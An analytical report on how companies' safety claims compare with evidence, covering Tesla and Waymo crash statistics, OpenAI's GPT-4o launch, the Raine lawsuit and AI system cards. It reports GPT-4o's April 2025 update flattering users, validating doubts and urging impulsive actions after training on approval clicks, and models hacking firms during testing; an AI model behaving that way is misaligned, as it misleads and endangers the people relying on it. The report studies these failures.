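Even a perfect experiment would measure the software together with the driver watching it, who corrects many of its mistakes before they become crashes. Reviewers may likewise have corrected Pieces' hospital summaries before anyone counted the errors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, ignored this in November 2025 at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion in stock. He told them that the company would look at its safety statistics and then "allow you to text and drive, essentially". Those statistics come from drivers whom Tesla requires to pay attention, so they cannot show what happens when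 drivers stop paying attention. Six months after the meeting, Tesla still had not allowed texting.

Tesla's European results are based on too few collisions to give a precise comparison. In its July figures, FSD had driven 23.8 million kilometres off the highway in five EU countries with six collisions, which the company presented as 2.8 times safer than manual driving. With only six collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.6. On highways, where there had been no major collisions, Tesla presented FSD as 8.5 times safer, but it could not have calculated that figure from zero collisions without some further assumption.

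### How Waymo measures the same thing

Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. Waymo puts the first reduction at 841 crashes, which implies that about 1,025 were expected and 185 occurred. Chance variation in the 185 would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The range for serious-injury crashes must be wider because there were far fewer of them.

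Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so all their miles and crashes are attributable to the software. Waymo compares these crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities over the same period. Its safety hub uses human crash rates for surface streets, so that highway driving doesn't dilute the comparison. Waymo also adjusts for the kinds of streets and neighbourhoods where its taxis go. It compares airbag crashes only with other airbag crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

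Waymo's staff wrote most of the papers behind this method, but they submit them to journals. One, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, there were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The breakdown is useful because a single average could hide a type of crash that the software makes more common. Waymo also publishes its data and works with outside researchers, including the reinsurer Swiss Re, which has a financial interest in knowing how often cars crash. But these partners are not independent testers, and Waymo still chose the questions.

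About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, according to a federal estimate that Tesla cites, so the human baseline for injuries depends on how an analyst accounts for the missing crashes. Airbag deployments leave less room for judgement. In June, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer airbag deployments than the human baseline, the same reduction as for injuries. This agreement would be unlikely if a reporting problem had produced the result.

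Vehicle age also affects Waymo's comparison, since its cars are newer than most on the same streets. Tesla's figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. In Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), Teslas without active safety features, mostly early models, had a major collision every 855,000 miles, compared with about every 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with those features, a 2.6-fold difference. An 82% reduction for Waymo means that human drivers have 5.6 times as many airbag crashes. Even if newer equipment explained the whole 2.6-fold difference and the same ratio applied on Waymo's streets, human drivers would still have about twice as many.

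The figures have other limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis run only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results don't show how safe they would be on a snowy rural highway. Deaths are also too rare to compare. Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, and at that rate only about three deaths would be expected in all of Waymo's driving. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative goes further, saying in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. His point has some force for minor bumps, which people often fail to report, but much less for airbag crashes.

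Crash rates also omit other kinds of harm, such as delays to ambulances. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite news reports that five Waymo cars blocked emergency crews during a shooting (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

Waymo had as strong a motive as Tesla to produce a flattering number. Its number was more believable because Waymo used a comparison group on the same streets, made data available for others to examine, and measured the same outcomes in each update. Waymo has reported serious-injury crashes at 127 million, 220 million and 270 million miles, so it could not easily drop that measure if the results turned bad. Tesla's headline figure has gone from ten times to seven, eight and nine. Tesla changed its method along the way, and the figure still relies on the tow-truck comparison.

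### Crash reports from Tesla's cars and robotaxis

NHTSA receives crash reports from both companies but doesn't require them to report how many miles their vehicles travelled, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla asks the agency to withhold details as confidential business information, and the senators wrote that no other reporting company does this routinely. They asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims. Reuters asked NHTSA about those claims in May, and the agency referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment and had taken no action against Tesla.

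Crash counts for Tesla's driver-assistance systems have been rising. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more deaths in heavily redacted filings that November. Use of FSD has also grown quickly, so these counts don't show whether the software is getting worse, but they are a reason to ask why Tesla publishes no fatality rate.

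Tesla's robotaxis should make a fairer comparison with Waymo, because some have run without a safety monitor in the car since January 22, 2026. Tesla's AI chief told investors on a July call that these cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Federal records compiled by Motorhead list three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Whether the claim was true depends on what counts as "notable", which has no fixed definition.

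The distance was also too short to show much. At the rate for hand-driven Teslas on busy town streets (0.76 major collisions per million miles), ordinary drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla would need nearly four million miles without a crash that set off an airbag to be 95% confident that its rate was lower.

By the end of September the driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles and had 24 reported crashes, at least one of which put someone in hospital. Motorhead says the record is getting worse, because there were three crashes in July, nine in August and six in September. But critics' figures can mislead too, and these monthly counts leave out mileage. If Tesla's two mileage figures count the same trips, most of the miles came after July, and the crash rate would have fallen from roughly one per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000.

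More seriously, a remote operator was driving in five Tesla robotaxi crashes, usually after the software had got stuck. Tesla nevertheless told NHTSA that its automated system was engaged in all five. Motorhead found no comparable case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. A crash rate for "driverless" cars means little unless the company says whether it includes such crashes.

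Former employees have described what Tesla knew internally. Reuters interviewed nine people who had labelled video from Tesla's cars to train FSD, and seven said they would not trust it to drive them. The labellers described cars that failed to brake for pedestrians or pull over for emergency vehicles. Reuters did not view the clips itself. Labellers also see clips that the company has selected, often because something went wrong, so their work shows that the failures happened but not how often.

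Musk had told investors that Tesla's system, unlike Waymo's, needed no high-precision local maps. But two employees with direct knowledge said that Tesla filmed the Austin service area for months before the robotaxi launch and had staff label its stop lights, signs and other features. In January 2026 Musk said the company had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Austin officials later put the number in their city at about 50, and the Bay Area cars had human drivers, as Tesla's permit required.

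### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had long told owners that they must supervise the system, but an administrative judge decided that these warnings did not stop the names from being misleading. According to the ruling, as quoted by Electrek (2026), Tesla's practice followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

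In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's decision, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" in its marketing. Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February 2026 that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and in January it dropped Autopilot as a product in the US. The case lasted more than two years and led Tesla to change what it calls its software.

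The name also mattered to a Miami jury in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

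The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had misled drivers by calling the system Autopilot. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, according to Michigan Public (2025), and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million.

Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the plaintiffs had blamed the car although the driver, McGee, "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. The jury did assign most of the blame to McGee. Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would cut the total award to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the award unchanged.

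The trial also raised doubts about Tesla's records. Tesla had said it did not have certain crash data, but the plaintiffs' side showed that it had received the data. Tesla said this was an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. But Tesla's published crash rates depend on the company finding and counting such data, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has been investigating whether it reports crashes properly.

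In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to throw out the verdict, and so did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The appeal concerns Autopilot in a 2019 car, so the ruling will not settle how safe FSD is now.

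## GPT-4o: the launch, the flattering update and the retirement

No regulator counts chatbot conversations that go wrong, so most of the evidence about OpenAI's GPT-4o comes from the company, its staff and the people suing it. OpenAI launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. An update in April 2025 made it flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, brought it back almost at once, and removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The company was unusually open about how the update went wrong, but said much less about its interest in keeping people coming back. Its reassurances about the launch are harder to judge because the most serious accusations are still unproven.

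### One week of testing

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. That October it announced a "preparedness" team to look for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o was the team's first big chance to apply its new procedures. A Washington Post investigation of July 2024, reprinted by the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed the work into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source told the Post. Some employees had complained. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

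OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to allow more safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but that it was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed and had booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming.

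These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Both sides agree that the tests took a week, and even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. The schedule probably cut into the time for analysing the results, since the team warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little of it. Held's statement may be accurate about the tests themselves, but it is more favourable than her colleague's account. The fallback counts in OpenAI's favour because it made a bad result easier to act on, though the only evidence for it is that colleague's account.

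### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he disclosed suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, say in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. They allege that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

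A complaint contains allegations, which nobody has yet had to prove. The Raines claim personal knowledge only of their own experiences. They make their claims about OpenAI "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe them but did not witness the events. Testimony is what witnesses say under oath, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides. The table sorts the main claims on this basis.

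| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The preparedness tests took one week | The Post's sources and OpenAI's preparedness team member | Both sides agree |
| One week was too short | Some employees | OpenAI disputes it |
| Altman chose the date to beat Google | The Raines' lawyers | Allegation |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff | The Raines' lawyers | Allegation |
| ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death | The Raines' lawyers | Allegation, which OpenAI denies |

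The lawyers' account of the launch draws heavily on the Post's but is harsher. They write that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned testing into a week, but the Post did not report how long the tests should have taken. They omit the fallback plan and the statement that a week was sufficient. They also say that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, beginning with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the next day. According to the Post, Sutskever had been absent since Altman returned after his brief dismissal the previous November. William Saunders, whom the lawyers quote on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had left in February, three months before the launch. Jan Leike better supports their case. He resigned days after the launch and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

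Another weakness of the argument from the compressed week of testing is that the preparedness tests covered catastrophes such as biological weapons. An extra month of them might have revealed nothing about how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager.

The lawyers have stronger evidence in test scores that OpenAI published in August 2025, in the system card for GPT-5. When testers sent GPT-4o a single harmful request, it scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions. In conversations of several turns it scored 73.5%, so it failed in about a quarter of them. If the longer conversations were also harder in other ways, length explains only part of the drop. Neither score gives the failure rate in ordinary use. But people talk to ChatGPT at length, and a perfect score on single messages is a badly misleading measure of safety in those conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged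 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

OpenAI answered the lawsuit that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, so the number does not refute the exchanges that the family's lawyers quote from the same chat history.

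### How approval can teach a model to flatter

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic reached all users on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, software scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of responses that agree with them, and they usually rate advice before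 finding out whether it was any good.

Suppose that a user shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight that training gives to approval, the reward is

(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

With these invented figures, the better-paid answer changes once approval counts for more than half of the total.

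| Weight on approval | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Suppose the weight starts at 20% and engineers test two changes that each raise it by 20 points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI described a similar effect in its update, which combined changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot confirm it.

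### Why OpenAI shipped the update

OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the explanation "paper thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also found it thin, but he welcomed the longer account that followed on May 2 and compared that account to a good report on a service outage.

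According to the longer account, automated tests of ability and behaviour before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions, although employees had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

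OpenAI then launched the update on the strength of the numbers, despite the testers' unease. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

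The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the A/B test also measured, so learning to flatter users would help a model pass. The average score could also rise if a new version slightly pleased most people but seriously harmed a few. The uneasy testers were the only check without these weaknesses.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

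### Did engagement decide it?

Seven months later, the New York Times published an investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025, before the flattering update, from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's postmortems do not mention these emails. A reader of the postmortems would conclude that the problem began on April 24 and ended with the rollback, even though the rollback probably restored the version people had been using earlier that month.

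The Times also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model and been overruled. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's description of that model as "too eager to keep the conversation going" and to validate the user. These may be the testers' own words from April or the reporters' summary from November. OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy would be close to false if testers had complained of excessive validation, but fair if they had only reported an odd tone.

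The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from autumn 2025. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to its internal messages. He said the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* connects the target to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which only very rapid revenue growth could justify.

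An October memo shows that OpenAI tracked daily use closely and believed that a safer model had made its product somewhat less appealing, though the memo cannot establish why the company approved an update in April. OpenAI had still released the safer model, which is hard to explain if it always put engagement first.

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety and later played this down. The Times' report that managers overruled the tone team supports this reading, as does the wording of OpenAI's postmortem. The company wrote that users "liked" the new version and listed "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but did not say whether people had used this version more. That figure would have been relevant to safety, because a person can return to a chatbot every day without being better off.

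The other reading is that OpenAI had weak evidence of a problem, misjudged it and then admitted the mistake. The quick rollback fits this, because a company determined to keep the extra engagement would have left the update in place for longer. The postmortem fits too, because it contains an admission that could hurt the company. OpenAI lost little by conceding that the model flattered people, since everyone knew that by May 2. But it also disclosed that its own testers had been uneasy, which hardly anyone outside the company knew, and this gave future plaintiffs evidence that it had disregarded a warning.

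These readings are partly compatible. OpenAI has acknowledged that it gave measures of user appeal more weight than the judgement of its expert testers. No public evidence shows that the people who approved the launch knew the update was dangerous. The postmortem described the sequence of events accurately, but its main distortion was that it treated users' approval as a matter of serving them well and omitted the value of that approval to the company.

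### Retired, restored and retired again

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some people had become attached to the model. Only paying subscribers got it back.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a newer model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. This stated reason is almost the same as the commercial one, since the company was openly giving subscribers what they wanted. But OpenAI had recently identified that style as a possible danger to people who rely on a chatbot emotionally. Suddenly withdrawing the model might also have hurt those people, so restoring it for a time was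 defensible on grounds of welfare as well as revenue.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's reason, which was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. As with Pieces' error rate, the percentage depends heavily on which total is used. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so including them lowers the percentage. If 5% of users paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% of the more than 700 million weekly users OpenAI claimed in August 2025 would be over 700,000 people, although the daily total would be lower.

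Low use is still a believable reason for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it removed GPT-5.1 on March 11. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models whose improvements had supposedly allowed OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, so the company was evidently retiring old models quickly.

A wish to limit lawsuits is the most obvious motive OpenAI might have left unstated. It announced the retirement one day before a San Francisco judge heard a request to combine the cases over ChatGPT, but so many cases were under way that almost any date that winter would have fallen near a court event. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers through its API, which lets them build the model into their own products. If it had acted mainly from fear that the model was dangerous, it would probably have withdrawn it there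 too. The continued sales fit both low use and a wish to limit lawsuits from ordinary ChatGPT users, so they don't favor either explanation.

### What internal documents can and cannot show

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could have shown that the April update flattered people, but no outside test could show what OpenAI's managers knew when they approved it. That information is in messages, test results and meeting notes, which a court can order a company to give to the other side in a lawsuit. The other side can also question witnesses, who risk prosecution if they lie under oath. Anonymous sources and company blog posts are not subject to either check.

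The most useful records on the April update would be the full A/B results, the testers' written comments and the messages in which managers approved the launch. If managers approved it after seeing both a warning about emotional harm and data showing that daily use was rising, that would be strong evidence that engagement outweighed safety. A dated plan for the 2024 launch, written before Google announced its event, would show whether Altman brought the release forward.

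Lawyers choose which of these records the public sees first. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the remark about the launch party also quoted in the Raine complaint. Both lawsuits rely on the same anonymous person who spoke to the Post, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The Lines complaint also cites Sutskever's description of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and Murati's accusation that he was "creating chaos". If accurate, these are serious judgements from senior people, but as quoted they concern Altman's general conduct, not the tests of GPT-4o.

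Quotations can also lose their context. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of how the model treated Adam Raine, but OpenAI was describing an update released after he died. The lawyers could still argue that the fault was older, as the March emails suggest, but the quotation does not show that. They also say that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. As the lawyers stress, the rules that replaced those guidelines in May 2024 told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", but they also told it to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources.

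Even a genuine email in its full context shows only what one person thought, and in a large company somebody objects to most launches. If staff object to 95% of unsafe launches and 80% of safe ones (invented figures), an objection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and hardly changes the odds that a launch was unsafe. An objection is much stronger evidence if it predicts the specific harm that followed, or if the writer was responsible for testing for that harm. Lawyers' predictions about such evidence are weaker evidence. For example, Gizmodo (2025) quotes Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, as saying the family expected to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release.

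No jury had heard that evidence by October 2026. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved combining Raine with 11 other cases and paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order made no finding about ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published the plaintiffs' motion to combine the cases in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and warned readers that the motion was "a partisan presentation".

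The states have since brought a claim closer to the one against Workado. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida had sued in June. The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The eight offices share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations. But the central question in the suits is whether OpenAI had evidence for what it told the public, and they give the states a way to seek its internal records.

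## Safety reports and safety commitments

OpenAI itself published some of the strongest evidence against GPT-4o, the self-harm scores in a later model's system card. Companies have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Critics object that the conclusions in these documents don't follow from the measurements, though they rarely accuse companies of inventing the measurements. They also object that companies tend to drop their most demanding promises before they fall due. A good deal of evidence supports both objections, but Anthropic had a better case for dropping its best-known promise than many of its critics acknowledged.

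### How a system card reaches "safe to release"

The simplest argument in a system card is that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer picks a skill that an attacker would need, tests the model on it and reports that the model failed. This argument holds only if the skill is necessary and the tests measured the model's full ability. A model that stops early, lacks a tool or puts its answer in the wrong format can fail a task it could have passed. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation".

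Once a model passes such tests, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse. It then needs evidence that the safeguards withstand determined attackers and that it uses them wherever the model runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model for which the company switched from one argument to the other. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. After studying past incidents, the company decided that severe attacks require three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks, while earlier models had fallen short on at least one.

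OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, so it gave the model that rating and turned on the matching safeguards. It did not treat the benchmark results as proof of danger. One benchmark covers only web applications, and another uses a simulated network with nobody defending it.

The rating, which decides which safeguards OpenAI must use, may have depended on very little data. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough to count as High. That model scored 87% on the consistency benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence and erred on the side of caution.

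### Two conclusions that the test results did not support

In 2025, AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, compared the claims in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the test results in the same reports. It concluded that the results mostly did not support the claims. The companies usually failed to explain why scores that looked strong meant a model was safe, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

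OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, meaning it would soon be unable to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below its High threshold, saying only that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The rating could still have been right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its mind, and readers need to know that if beating experts isn't enough to show that a model is dangerous.

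Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 left a similar gap for cyberattacks. The company treated hacking challenges on simulated networks as key indicators of catastrophic risk. In one set, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none of the four. For three larger simulations, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally performed better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but readers could not see from the report how it had reached that conclusion.

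AI Lab Watch also found signs of poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company allowed for several attempts. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of another research benchmark, while METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had got 0.51.

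The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex this way on hacking puzzles, which reflects the danger better than scoring a single attempt would.

All three of these errors made a model look safer than it was. They also made it look less capable, which doesn't help sales, so haste may explain them just as well as a commercial motive. The blog chose its examples because they were striking, and they don't show how large the typical error was or that the models were dangerous. AI Lab Watch itself thought that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities and that only Meta's argument was wrong.

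### Whether the 2026 reports are better

OpenAI now explains its reasoning on cybersecurity much more fully. The GPT-5.3-Codex card states why the company chose each benchmark and why a pass is not conclusive. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that a cautious model doesn't appear incapable. In biology, it has largely stopped arguing that its models are too weak to need High safeguards. It applies those safeguards even though every model in the card scored below the median expert's 42% on one test of laboratory protocols.

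Anthropic has become more open about what its tests cannot show. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't establish that the risk is high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models come out before they finish.

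A similar problem arose with tests of whether Claude could automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for this ability. But Anthropic (2026) also said that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". These admissions weaken the company's case, and they mean that its determination rests partly on the opinion of its staff.

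Even a well-argued card may describe a different set-up from the one that causes trouble. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI says that published evaluations may not have represented how companies used their models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the July 2026 test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing. Readers can learn little about a model without its safeguards from a card that correctly concludes it is safe to release with them.

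The 2026 reports therefore explain more than the 2025 reports but give less assurance, because the models now do well on many of the tests that once showed they were weak.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card on April 16, about three weeks later. Paying subscribers could use the model from the first day. Google had the model's benchmark results ready for the launch, including first place on Chatbot Arena.

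Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch during the gap that Google considered the release experimental. The company wanted feedback first and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. She also said that Google had already done its safety testing.

Google was early by that standard, because the model did not become generally available until June. But Google decides what to call experimental, and the label does not change what the model can do or who can use it. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and this model was its most capable. The delay shows that Google could prepare its favourable numbers for launch day and publish the safety report later, though it is not evidence that the safety results were bad.

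### What companies choose to study

A company can also leave a subject out of its research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, o3-mini, the researchers classified 1,178 papers as work on safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a product.

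Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, hallucinations or copyright. Corporate safety research concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons to avoid investigating or publicising problems that could hurt sales or invite regulation.

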